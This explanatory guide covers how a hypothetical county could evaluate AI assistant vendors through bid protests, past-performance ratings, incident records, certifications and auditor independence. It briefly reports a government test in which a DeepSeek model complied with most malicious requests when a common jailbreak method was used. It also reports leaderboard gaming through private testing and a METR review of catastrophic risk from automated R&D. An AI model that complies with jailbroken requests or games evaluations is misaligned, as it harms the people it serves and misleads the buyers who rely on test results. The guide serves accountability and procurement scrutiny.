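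To test whether its tool rewards style, the county could have a language model rewrite B's plain proposal without changing any facts, then score both versions with the tool. Any difference between the two scores would be due to style.

Even a fair tool can leave officials with a decision they cannot explain. Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* describes an official who adopts a tool's fifty-page report because it contains no obvious errors. The file looks thorough, but nobody in the agency can defend the analysis. Human evaluators can answer questions about their reasons, whereas the tool's workings may be a vendor's secret. Tillipman wants tools to give readable reasons that follow the published criteria and cite passages in the bid, and wants evaluators to be able to reject those reasons. The county's panel would meet these conditions if it used AI only to locate each test report and chose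 the scores itself.

### Bid protests

When a losing bidder protests a federal award, GAO checks whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the published criteria, and whether any error could have changed the outcome. It does not score the bids again, so a bidder cannot win merely by arguing that it deserved a higher score.

Reviewers allow officials some freedom in interpreting their own criteria. Timm describes a 2026 case in which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration paid 15% more for a firm that planned to use Google's Gemini to keep documents up to date. The criteria did not mention AI, but GAO found a sufficient "nexus" between them and the firm's plan. The county might therefore be able to defend crediting B's test data under a vague safety factor. Giving A's essay almost no credit would be harder to defend unless the county had published the table of evidence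 levels.

Unequal treatment and poor records have led to overturned awards. In January 2026, GAO upheld two firms' protests against a Defense Intelligence Agency award (*Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC*, 2026). SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency's Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation* attributes the outcome to both faults. Owen (2026) notes that this was GAO's only decision that month in favor of a protester, so such wins are not routine. Law360's *Feds Ordered To Revisit Lock-And-Dam Contract Award* reports that a Court of Federal Claims judge also scrapped an Army Corps of Engineers award for a lock and dam in Oklahoma because uneven evaluation might have decided the winner.

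To win a GAO protest over unequal treatment, a protester must show that its bid was nearly identical to the winner's in the feature that earned credit. Evidence levels make such comparisons easy, which helps a careful panel defend its scores but also helps a protester show where a careless panel was inconsistent. If the caseworker re-marks 50 of B's answers, someone has to re-mark 50 of C's as well.

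Good records also protect an award. In another contest between the two firms, for work at three Army test centres, Southwest Range protested against Trax's win. GAO denied the protest because the Army's comparison of the bids was reasonable, adequately documented and consistent with the solicitation. More losing bidders may soon have access to such comparisons. Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) describes a rule proposed in June that would give a redacted copy of the award decision to some firms that protest directly to an agency.

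A county answers to state law rather than GAO, but it needs much the same file. For every claim, the panel should keep the three numbers, the page of the bid that supports them, each evaluator's first score and the reason for any change. The official who makes the award then has to explain why B is worth $140,000 a year more than C, a judgement the totals can't supply. The official might write that B supplied test cases for all four harms, while C has never tested whether its assistant passes urgent cases to a caseworker, and that a claimant could lose an appeal if it doesn't.

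## Checking the vendor's past record

A test result describes an assistant on the day it was tested. A vendor's record on earlier contracts covers a longer period and shows how the company responded when something went wrong. If bidder B told three customers about serious errors within a day and fixed each error, the county has some reason to believe B's promise to do the same.

The same contracts are much weaker evidence of how often the new assistant will give a wrong appeal date, because those customers may have used an older model, or the same model with different documents and filters.

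Before counting an earlier contract as evidence, the county needs to know how similar the work was, how long ago it ended and whether anyone checked the assistant's answers. A customer that never checked the assistant for errors will report no problems, even if it gave people wrong answers.

### Federal ratings of contractors

The US government keeps its formal record of contractors' performance in the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS). *Subpart 42.15* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires agencies to rate performance on most larger contracts at least once a year and again when the work ends. A contracting officer or program manager typically writes the evaluation, with comments from technical staff and, where appropriate, the product's users. The evaluation covers the product's quality, the contractor's cost control, punctuality and management, and sometimes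 the contractor's use of small subcontractors. Each factor gets one of five ratings and a written explanation.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exceptional | Meets the contract's requirements and exceeds many of them, with few minor problems |
| Very good | Meets the requirements and exceeds some, with some minor problems |
| Satisfactory | Meets the requirements, and the fixes for minor problems seem adequate |
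| Marginal | Misses some requirements and has a serious problem without a fix so far |
| Unsatisfactory | Misses most requirements and will probably not recover |

The contractor has 14 days to comment on the evaluation. If it disagrees with the rating, someone above the contracting officer reviews the dispute, but the agency makes the final decision. The contractor's reply stays with the evaluation, which other agencies use for three years after the contract ends, or six years for construction contracts.

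Past performance records have no separate rating for safety. Officials compare the vendor's performance with the contract's requirements, so a vendor whose assistant gives wrong dates may still be rated "satisfactory" if the contract set no maximum error rate.

The hypothetical county cannot look up the ratings, because the codified rule restricts them to government personnel and the contractor concerned for as long as agencies may use them to choose vendors. Agencies must post certain serious events, such as a termination for default, within three days, and the county can look up most of these. It could also ask bidders for copies of their evaluations, if the agencies' markings allow this. It should ask for all of them from the past three years, because otherwise A will send only the best ones.

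### What auditors found

For a long time, agencies did not complete many of the required performance assessments. GAO's *Federal Contractors* (2009) estimated that seven large agencies and military departments had assessed 31% of the contracts that required it in fiscal 2007, and the Department of Homeland Security had assessed 13%. Past performance was the most important non-cost factor, or tied for it, in 38% of the 62 solicitations GAO examined, but many of the 121 contracting officials it interviewed said that past performance rarely decided an award. They doubted that the ratings were objective and found it hard to judge whether old work was relevant to a new contract.

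Agencies also used different rating factors at the time. A 2013 rule change introduced common factors and made CPARS compulsory, according to Crowell's *FAR Amended to Standardize Past Performance Evaluations* (2013).

Standard categories did not produce careful evaluations. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Audits on Assessing Contractor Performance* (2017) reviewed 238 evaluations from 18 defence offices and found that 200 broke the rules. Some had explanations too thin to justify the rating, left out required factors or did not properly describe the work. Officials completed 83 evaluations late, by an average of 73 days. The auditors blamed poor training, weak procedures and software that let officials submit a rating without an explanation. They did not choose the evaluations at random, so the failure rate may not apply to the whole department. Across the department, the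 share of evaluations completed on time rose from 21% in fiscal 2008 to 74% in 2016.

Wrong ratings can mislead the next buyer, which makes them a more serious problem than late or thin evaluations. *USAID enlists artificial intelligence to fix contractor evaluations* (Igoe, 2021) quotes a 2019 review by the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development. No contract in the sample was rated below satisfactory, and the average rating was 4 out of 5. The two worst performers had achieved 27% and 10% of their expected results, yet their average ratings were 5 and 4.5.

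Ratings elsewhere have clustered in the middle of the scale. Igoe cites a consulting group's data showing that "satisfactory" became more common after 2014, while the two higher ratings became rarer. Stephanie Kostro of the Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, explained that any other rating takes much more justification and exposes the agency to challenges. One contractor complained of evaluations that were full of praise but gave a score of only "satisfactory".

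A buyer with access to an evaluation should read the explanation before the rating. A "marginal" rating is worth following up by phone, because an official went to some trouble to give it. A "very good" rating supported by only two vague sentences is little more useful as evidence than the vendor's own marketing.

### The current rules

The rewrite of the federal regulation also covers Part 42, which contains the CPARS rules. DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (2026) requires defence contracting officers to use the new text from 16 March 2026. According to the Labor Department's *Class Deviation for FAR Part 42 in Support of Executive Order 14275*, agencies may now use past performance information throughout a purchase, not only to choose a winner. The new text also sets 1 April 2026 as the end date for marking evaluations as source selection information.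 A vendor may find unmarked evaluations easier to show to a county.

Drafts of the fiscal 2026 defence act would have replaced subjective ratings with a focus on significant negative events. The law firm PilieroMazza notes that Congress left this change out of the final act, signed on 18 December 2025. It has some appeal for AI safety, since a report such as "the assistant disclosed 40 claimants' files in March" is more useful to the next buyer than "very good". But an agency that never checks its assistant's answers would have no negative events to report, so its vendor would look as safe as one whose customer checks every week and finds no problems.

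Section 824 of the act did become law. It gives the Defense Department until 18 December 2026 to issue guidance on when to accept commercial work as past performance and how to validate references from private customers. The guidance must also cover alternatives, such as demonstrations and tests, for purchases with little precedent. GovWin's *Small Business Sections in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2026) predicts that this will reduce the advantage of incumbents. The section does not bind the county, but the county could copy it by accepting a hospital or an insurer as a reference for bidder C.

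### An Italian utility that audited its contractors

Ratings can work much better than CPARS when buyers base them on regular inspections. After fatal accidents during maintenance of its electrical network, Acea, which supplies electricity and water in and around Rome, began rating the contractors that do this work. Decarolis and colleagues, who helped design parts of the system, analyse the results in the 2023 version of *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*.

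Acea's engineers listed 136 things to check, such as the materials, the machinery, safety on site and the legal status of the workers. Inspectors marked each item they could check as compliant or not, about 34 items per audit. Acea drew lots to decide which sites they visited and which engineers went. It then combined each contractor's marks from the past 12 months into an index between 0 and 1, giving some items more weight than others. The plan was to award each contract to the bidder with the highest score on

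0.75 × (1 − price ÷ reserve price) + 0.25 × index

Under this formula, a firm with an index of 0.9 can match the score of a firm with an index of 0.3 even if its price is higher by 20% of the reserve price.

When the audits began in October 2007, contractors believed Acea was only replacing its paper forms, and they complied with about 25% of the audited items. In December, Acea announced that the marks would count towards future awards. Over the next 13 months, it held four more meetings, told each firm its own index in private and published the overall distribution. Compliance passed 80% before the May 2010 auction, the first under the new formula, and later settled at around 90%. Compliance on site safety alone was 31% before the announcement, 75% between the announcement and that auction, and 92% under the new formula.

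Inspection alone does not seem to explain the change, because compliance jumped after the announcement and not when the new audits began. Contractors also improved most on the items with the most weight. Acea's contracts had always included penalties, but the company never enforced them because the Italian courts were too inefficient. In the 2016 version of the study, Decarolis and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the fact that contractors could no longer cut corners without consequence, since doing so could now lose them the next contract.

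The researchers had a comparison group for the service customers received, but not for compliance. Blackouts fell relative to those at other utilities. Acea did not rate its water contractors, and its water service had no such improvement.

Prices barely changed overall. Contractors' discounts first grew by about 6% of the reserve price, probably because contractors needed contracts to earn marks, and then shrank by about as much. The study values the reduction in blackouts at €6.6 million a year and the safety gains at €3.5 million to €5.3 million, against an extra cost of €2.2 million in the worst case. The safety figure is the least reliable because it uses an old rule of thumb to estimate deaths from the number of small lapses.

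Even so, Acea's new managers dropped the scoring formula in 2011 after 36 auctions. Contractors had opposed it, and the study estimates that it cut the average winner's profit by about 12%. Its legality was also doubtful, because EU law generally requires award criteria to concern the bid, not the bidder. Compliance stayed high for years afterwards, but the old ratings may not be the only reason, since Acea kept the audits and let inspectors stop work over major violations.

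The method depends on conditions the county lacks. Acea awarded about 43 similar contracts a year, and its contractors wanted more work from it, whereas the county may buy one assistant in five years. An inspector can see a missing helmet, but only someone who knows the rule can spot a wrong appeal date. The quality of a contractor's machinery also changes more slowly than that of a rented language model, which the provider may replace between audits.

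Counties could create some of these conditions together. If 40 counties each checked 50 randomly chosen answers a month against the same list, they would have 2,000 marked answers monthly, and a vendor that did badly in one county could lose business in the other 39. The counties would first have to agree on what counts as a wrong date and agree to record which version of the assistant gave it. Each county would also need to record the vendor's performance when its contract ends, though few officials like doing this work for the next buyer's benefit.

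### Ratings and new firms

Any system that rewards a good record may keep out firms that have none. Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020), in *Past Performance and Entry in Procurement*, tested this with 243 participants in a Rome laboratory. In each game, two established firms competed in three auctions, and a third firm with lower costs could join the last auction or take a fixed payment instead. The winner of each auction chose whether to deliver low quality or high quality, which cost more. In the versions with ratings, an established firm that had just delivered high quality received double its bid if it won the next auction. The newcomer received its bid multiplied by 1, 1.5 or 2, equivalent to starting with the lowest, a middle or the highest rating.

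In the first auction, 18% of winners delivered high quality without ratings, compared with about 80% with ratings. Newcomers were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to enter when they started with a middle or top rating. They entered less often when they started with the lowest rating, but the drop was not statistically significant. The buyer paid about 5% more on average when newcomers started with the middle rating, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 12% more when they started with the top rating.

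The game was far simpler than an AI purchase, and all the players could see the quality after each auction. But the result supports giving newcomers an average score, as Acea did for any firm with fewer than seven audits in a year. Similarly, US federal law (section 1126 of title 41) forbids agencies to rate a firm with no record either favourably or unfavourably. GSA lists that section among the statutes that the rewritten Part 42 still reflects.

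Giving new vendors an average score tempts a company with a bad record to close and reopen under another name. The county can ask each bidder to name its predecessors and the earlier employers of the people who will run the assistant. In the experiment, quality collapsed in the last auction, when winners had no future contract to gain. A vendor that plans to leave the public sector may also let quality drop, even if its record is good.

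### Records of AI failures

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers disclosed incidents in which their models misbehaved. The county can ask any bidder that uses one of these models what the bidder changed in response. An answer such as "we now block that function" is easy to check in a demonstration.

Public databases cover a wider range of companies. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely heavily on news reports, so they mostly contain failures that a journalist noticed. In March 2024, for example, the news site The Markup tested New York City's chatbot for business owners and found that it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. A county buying a similar assistant should read that story. But it should not judge vendors by the number of entries alone, because large vendors have more customers and attract more reporters.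 A vendor with four incidents among 200 customers has a better record than a vendor with one incident among five customers.

Enforcement actions are rarer and more detailed. A hospital could learn from the Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies exactly which claim to question. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv Technologies of making false claims about how well its AI security scanners detected weapons, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. According to Crowell, New York's attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, so more cases may follow there. A settlement does not prove the allegation, so the county should let the bidder explain it. A search that finds nothing means very little for a firm as new as C.

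### Vendors that disclose their failures

All these records can make an honest vendor look worse than a secretive one. Suppose vendors A and B each sell an assistant that made six serious errors last year. B reviewed its logs, found three of the errors and told its customers. A did not review its logs and found none. An evaluator who counts reported incidents will prefer A.

The county can avoid this by scoring vendors on how they responded to their errors. It would ask all bidders to list the serious errors they know of from the past two years, describe how they look for such errors, and sign their answers. The solicitation could then include a table like this one. The deductions shown here are invented.

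| What the county finds | Points lost out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The vendor disclosed the error, and a customer or a test confirms the fix | 0 |
| The vendor disclosed the error but cannot show that it fixed it | 3 |
| The vendor lists no errors and cannot show how it looks for them | 3 |
| The error came back after the vendor said it had fixed it | 5 |
| The vendor knew of the error and left it off the list | 10 |

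B would lose nothing if its fixes worked, and A would lose 3 points for not looking. The largest deduction requires solid proof, such as a customer's email reporting the error to the vendor.

A vendor could exploit the first row by disclosing many serious failures and fixing each one only after it had hurt somebody. The county might therefore set a separate limit for the worst harms, perhaps rejecting any bidder that has exposed personal data twice in two years. That limit would again give vendors some reason to hide failures, so it should cover only those the county would not accept from any vendor.

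### Calling other customers

The county can often learn more from a vendor's other customers than from any database, provided it talks to the right ones. A bidder asked for three references will name its three most satisfied customers. The county should instead ask for a list of all customers that have used the product in the past three years, including those that left, and choose whom to call. It should speak to someone who uses the assistant every day, since the official who bought it may want to defend the choice.

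These questions would suit the benefits office:

- What do people ask your assistant, and which version do you use?
- Does anyone check its answers? How many, how often, and how many were wrong?
- What was its most serious mistake, and did you or the vendor find it?
- How long did the vendor take to tell you and to fix it? Did the mistake come back?
- Has the vendor ever changed the model without telling you first?
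- Did the system perform as well as the bid said it would?
- Did the vendor ask for more money after it had won?
- Are the people who set up your system still working on it?
- Does your contract limit what you can tell us?

The answer to the second question determines how much weight the other answers deserve. If an office doesn't check the assistant's answers, "We've had no complaints" is weak evidence, because a claimant who misses a deadline may never learn that the assistant gave the wrong date. An office that checked 300 answers and found eight errors gives the county more useful evidence, even if it sounds less satisfied.

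To treat bidders equally, the county should ask the same questions of the same number of customers for each bidder where it can, and record the answers. Because some bidders may have few customers to call (C has only two), the county should state in the solicitation how it will handle a shorter list.

### Comparing long and short records

Suppose the calls and documents show that vendor A had no serious safety failure on 18 of 20 contracts, vendor B on 9 of 10 and vendor C on 2 of 2. C has the highest success rate, but a vendor that fails on one contract in three still has a 44% chance of completing its first two without a failure.

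A common remedy is to give every bidder the same imaginary record and add the real one to it. If the county thinks that about 80% of such contracts go well, it could start each bidder with eight clean contracts out of ten. Statisticians call this a Beta(8,2) prior. The estimated chance that the next contract will be clean is then

(8 + clean contracts) ÷ (10 + all contracts)

| Bidder | Clean contracts | Raw share | Adjusted estimate |
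|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 26 ÷ 30 = 0.87 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85 |
| C | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83 |

A firm with no contracts would get the average score, 0.80, which worked well for newcomers in the experiment. C now comes narrowly last. If the county gave the vendor's record 10 points, A would get 8.7, B 8.5 and C 8.3. These gaps are far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, which have a standard deviation of about 0.06 for A and 0.10 for C, or 0.6 and 1.0 points.

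The vendors' ranking also depends on the starting assumption. If the county believed that 90% of contracts go well and started every vendor with nine good contracts out of ten, A and B would both score 0.90 and C would score 0.92. The county should therefore choose the starting record before it sees the bids, and should be wary of basing it on ratings as generous as those in the USAID sample.

A single failure lowers the estimate most for a small firm. One more failed contract would lower A's estimate from 0.87 to 0.84, and C's from 0.83 to 0.77. Before marking C down for a wrong date, the county should call the customer and ask whether the assistant made the error by itself or was using an outdated rulebook that the customer had supplied.

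## Using third-party evaluations

Bidders can also attach a third-party evaluation, which is a test, audit or certification by someone other than the vendor or the buyer. In the invented competition, bidder A attaches an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor's report on its data security and a safety review of the model it rents. All three are genuine, but the buyer can't estimate from them how often A's assistant gets an appeal date wrong.

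A person scoring the bids may still want to reward A, because outside approval feels like proof. The county therefore needs to find out what each third-party evaluator examined and how much influence the vendor had over the result.

### Certificates about the company

Before a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, auditors from a certification body read its documents on how it manages AI, interview its staff and check that they follow the procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The auditors do not have to test the product itself, and the standard sets no maximum error rate.

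Each certificate also has a scope, which may be one product line or one office. The company must keep a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it uses and explains why it leaves out any of the 38 in the standard's annex. The county should ask for the certificate and the statement, since A's certificate may cover only hospital scheduling software.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses how a company protects its systems and data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report describes the company's controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over several months and lists any exceptions. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but privacy is optional. A benefits office has good reason to want a Type 2 report that includes privacy, because one stolen password could expose thousands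 of files. The report is unlikely to show whether a member of the public can get another claimant's details by asking the assistant in the right way.

Some newer schemes also test the product. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering that pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes technical tests and quarterly retesting. That frequency makes sense because these products change so often. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so the account is likely to be favorable. Buyers still need the test results, because the certificate alone shows only that the product met the scheme's minimum standard.

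The county could make a security report a pass/fail requirement for any firm that stores claimants' data and give certificates no points when scoring accuracy. It could accept a Type 1 report at award and require a Type 2 report within a year to keep bidder C in the competition.

### Tests of how systems behave

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face-recognition software for more than 20 years. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen and publishes the results under each developer's name. In a 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. When the algorithms compared two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. Some algorithms had much smaller differences,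 but buyers could not have identified those algorithms from brochures.

Even with this test, the buyer has more to check, because the version that a developer sends to NIST may not be the one it sells, and a police force's cameras may take worse pictures than those in the test. NIST has no equivalent test for assistants that answer questions about benefits.

Government tests of language models mostly concern national security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. A buyer could have used this result directly to assess a bidder that rented that DeepSeek model.

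The US government keeps much of its other testing private. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to give CAISI early versions of their models. In June 2026, a presidential order added classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the government also kept its framework for reviewing these models private, which annoyed smaller developers. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish the framework.

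A bidder can truthfully write that the US government has tested its model, but the buyer has no way to see the result. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials are not blocking releases, so the test does not amount to approval. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes more of its findings, but it focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks and does not certify products.

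Public trackers and leaderboards compare many models on the same tests. They can give the county a reason to question a bidder that rents a low-ranked model, provided the bidder names the exact model. "Built on Gemini" is not specific enough, because Google sells several models under that name.

A high rank doesn't guarantee correct appeal dates, however. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complains that many evaluations fail to measure how much a model's responses vary with the prompt. Booz Allen evaluates AI for clients, so Syphard has a commercial interest, but his complaint matters for an office whose claimants phrase the same question differently.

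### Who pays the auditor

Vendors usually choose and pay the firms that certify or test them. The best evidence of how much this arrangement matters comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, instead of letting it choose one. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and engineers repeated a sample of the readings, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

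Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% did. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

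Part of this should apply to AI. A tester who hopes for more work from bidder A has the same reason to be lenient as a Gujarat auditor, and an ambiguous answer leaves more room for leniency than a pollution reading. Back-checks may even work better for AI, because a tester can save the assistant's answers for someone else to grade again, whereas a chimney's emissions change from day to day.

The county's situation also differs from Gujarat's in other ways. Gujarat had a regulator with power over every factory, a legal limit for each pollutant, and enough qualified auditors to assign at random. The county has three bidders and no agreed limit for wrong dates, and few firms know how to test a benefits assistant. The experiment also changed several things together, so it cannot show which mattered most. If most of the improvement came from the back-checks, paying the tester from a central fund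 would achieve little by itself.

Competition among auditors may make them more lenient. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more competitors passed cars more often and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The data are observational, but they suggest that a growing market for AI audits could favour lenient auditors if vendors can choose their auditor.

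A county could copy the cheaper parts of the Gujarat system by choosing one tester for all the bidders, paying the fee itself, and then having caseworkers re-mark a fifth of the answers. For a 600-question test, that is 120 answers, or six hours' work at three minutes each. If the tester reported 9 wrong dates in the 600, the caseworkers should find about two in their sample. If they find ten, the county should not rely on the tester's figure.

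If testing cost $15,000 per assistant (an invented price), testing all three would cost $45,000, which is a lot for one office. Forty counties splitting the bill through a purchasing cooperative would pay $1,125 each. Sharing the tests would also give vendors less reason to complain that every customer wants a different one.

### The weapons scanner and its test report

A vendor can also influence a report after testing ends, as Evolv Technologies appears to have done with a report on its AI weapons scanner. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner in 2021, and Evolv used the public version of the report in its marketing.

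The BBC later obtained a fuller version of the report. In 24 walk-throughs with large knives, the scanner missed the knife 42% of the time, a result the public version omitted. IPVM, a security-equipment trade publication, reported from emails it had obtained that Evolv had helped edit the report. Evolv argued that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would help attackers. This is a fair reason to keep some details from the public, but it does not explain keeping them from a school about to buy the scanner.

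In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner and stabbed another student. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which produced a 50% false alarm rate. The commission's 2024 settlement with Evolv let some schools cancel their contracts and prohibits the company from making unsupported claims about what its scanners detect. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It said the case concerned its past marketing, not whether the scanners work.

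A school official who didn't understand the scanner could still have avoided this problem by asking the university for the full report and checking whether Evolv had seen a draft. The county should likewise get each report from the evaluator instead of the bidder, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

### Choosing the best of several results

Even an honest and complete report can mislead if the vendor commissioned several and submitted only the best. Suppose Vendor A's assistant gives the wrong date in 3% of answers, and the county gives full marks for an error rate of 2% or less. In a test with 200 questions, A has a 28% chance of getting full marks by luck. If A pays for five such tests and submits the best result, the chance rises to 81%. With 2,000 questions per test, it is below 3% even for the best of five.

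Chatbot Arena is a popular public ranking of AI models in which visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. To show how much luck can affect scores, they submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart.

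"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes, estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30%. Companies can use that data to train models to win more votes on the site. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, so they had a stake in the findings too.

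LMArena, which ran the site, replied that it had publicly announced its policy on private testing and that any developer could test models privately. It disputed several of the paper's figures, including the share of open models. Its best argument was that a published score relies on votes cast after the model's release, so a version that scored well in private testing by luck would then score lower.

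That argument accounts for luck but not for a company that uses private tests to learn what voters like. It also assumes that customers get the ranked version. In April 2025, an "experimental" version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. The version Meta had released came 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena changed its policies and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

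The county can ask bidders to include outside tests in the signed list of all tests they have run in the past year. It can also ask each testing firm how many times it tested the product and whether the bidder saw the results before deciding which to submit. A confidentiality clause may prevent a firm from answering, but the bidder can waive it.

### What a critical review contains

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also reviews developers' arguments about safety. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines one argument from Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

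A vendor that rents the model could truthfully write that METR had reviewed the developer's risk report, and an evaluator who read no further might mistake that for approval. A competitor could just as easily exaggerate METR's criticism. METR objected to the support for the claim, but the risk itself may still be very low.

Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR also used some it received for an earlier review. A buyer therefore knows that part of the evidence is confidential but cannot judge how much that part matters.

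The review covers one kind of risk, and only for models up to Opus 4.6, so it is no evidence about a more capable model. It also does not show whether an assistant will give the county correct appeal dates, since an assistant can be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still get dates wrong every day.

Outside criticism can lead a developer to correct its report. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how it did the work, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A buyer who receives a developer's safety report should check whether anyone has reviewed it and which version the reviewer read. Few county offices could assess such a report unaided. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, runs to 186 pages and covers three kinds of catastrophic risk.

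Critics have questioned the independence of evaluators such as METR. According to Curi, METR says it takes no money from the leading AI developers, but some of its people have personal ties to them. One of the lead outside investigators of an OpenAI hacking incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials respond that the field is small and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

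These ties are worth disclosing, but METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that the ties do not stop METR from reaching unwelcome conclusions. A lenient evaluator with no personal ties may be a bigger problem for buyers. The county can ask an evaluator for any unfavourable results it has published about companies that gave it access.

### Auditors under the White House accord

More outside audits of AI developers should begin soon. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up strong internal controls and have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board will then consider the findings. *Trump, AI CEOs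 sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which could be a much larger job than assessing internal controls.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls, all by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* notes that the companies only "aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by that date.

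A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

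The accord also leaves each company to hire its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might assess controls it had helped to design. The objection is sound, although Desai's firm would benefit from stricter rules on who may audit.

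An industry body could in principle do what Gujarat's regulator did and assign the evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms police themselves. The developers would still need to give up control over who tests their models and what the testers publish.

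The accord changes little for the county before award. Bidders A, B and C build on other companies' models and have promised nothing under the accord. If one of them cites an audit under the accord next year, the county should ask whether the auditor has finished and whether the findings cover the model version on offer.

### Questions to ask of any report

A caseworker can answer most of the following questions from the first few pages of a report, or by phoning the evaluator.

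| Question | Reassuring answer | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | A buyer, a public body or a shared fund | The vendor paid, and the evaluator wants more work from it |
| Who chose the tests? | The evaluator or a buyer | The vendor supplied the questions or ruled out certain subjects |
| What access did the evaluator have? | The working product, with its logs and settings | A demonstration, documents or selected answers |
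| Which version? | The exact release on offer, with the same filters | An older release, or no version named |
| Which use? | The same task and the same kind of user | The underlying model alone, or a different task |
| What did the report leave out? | It lists the omissions, and the buyer can see them in confidence | A summary only, or an unknown number of other tests |
| Could the vendor block or edit it? | The vendor could correct factual errors only | The vendor approved the text or could stop publication |

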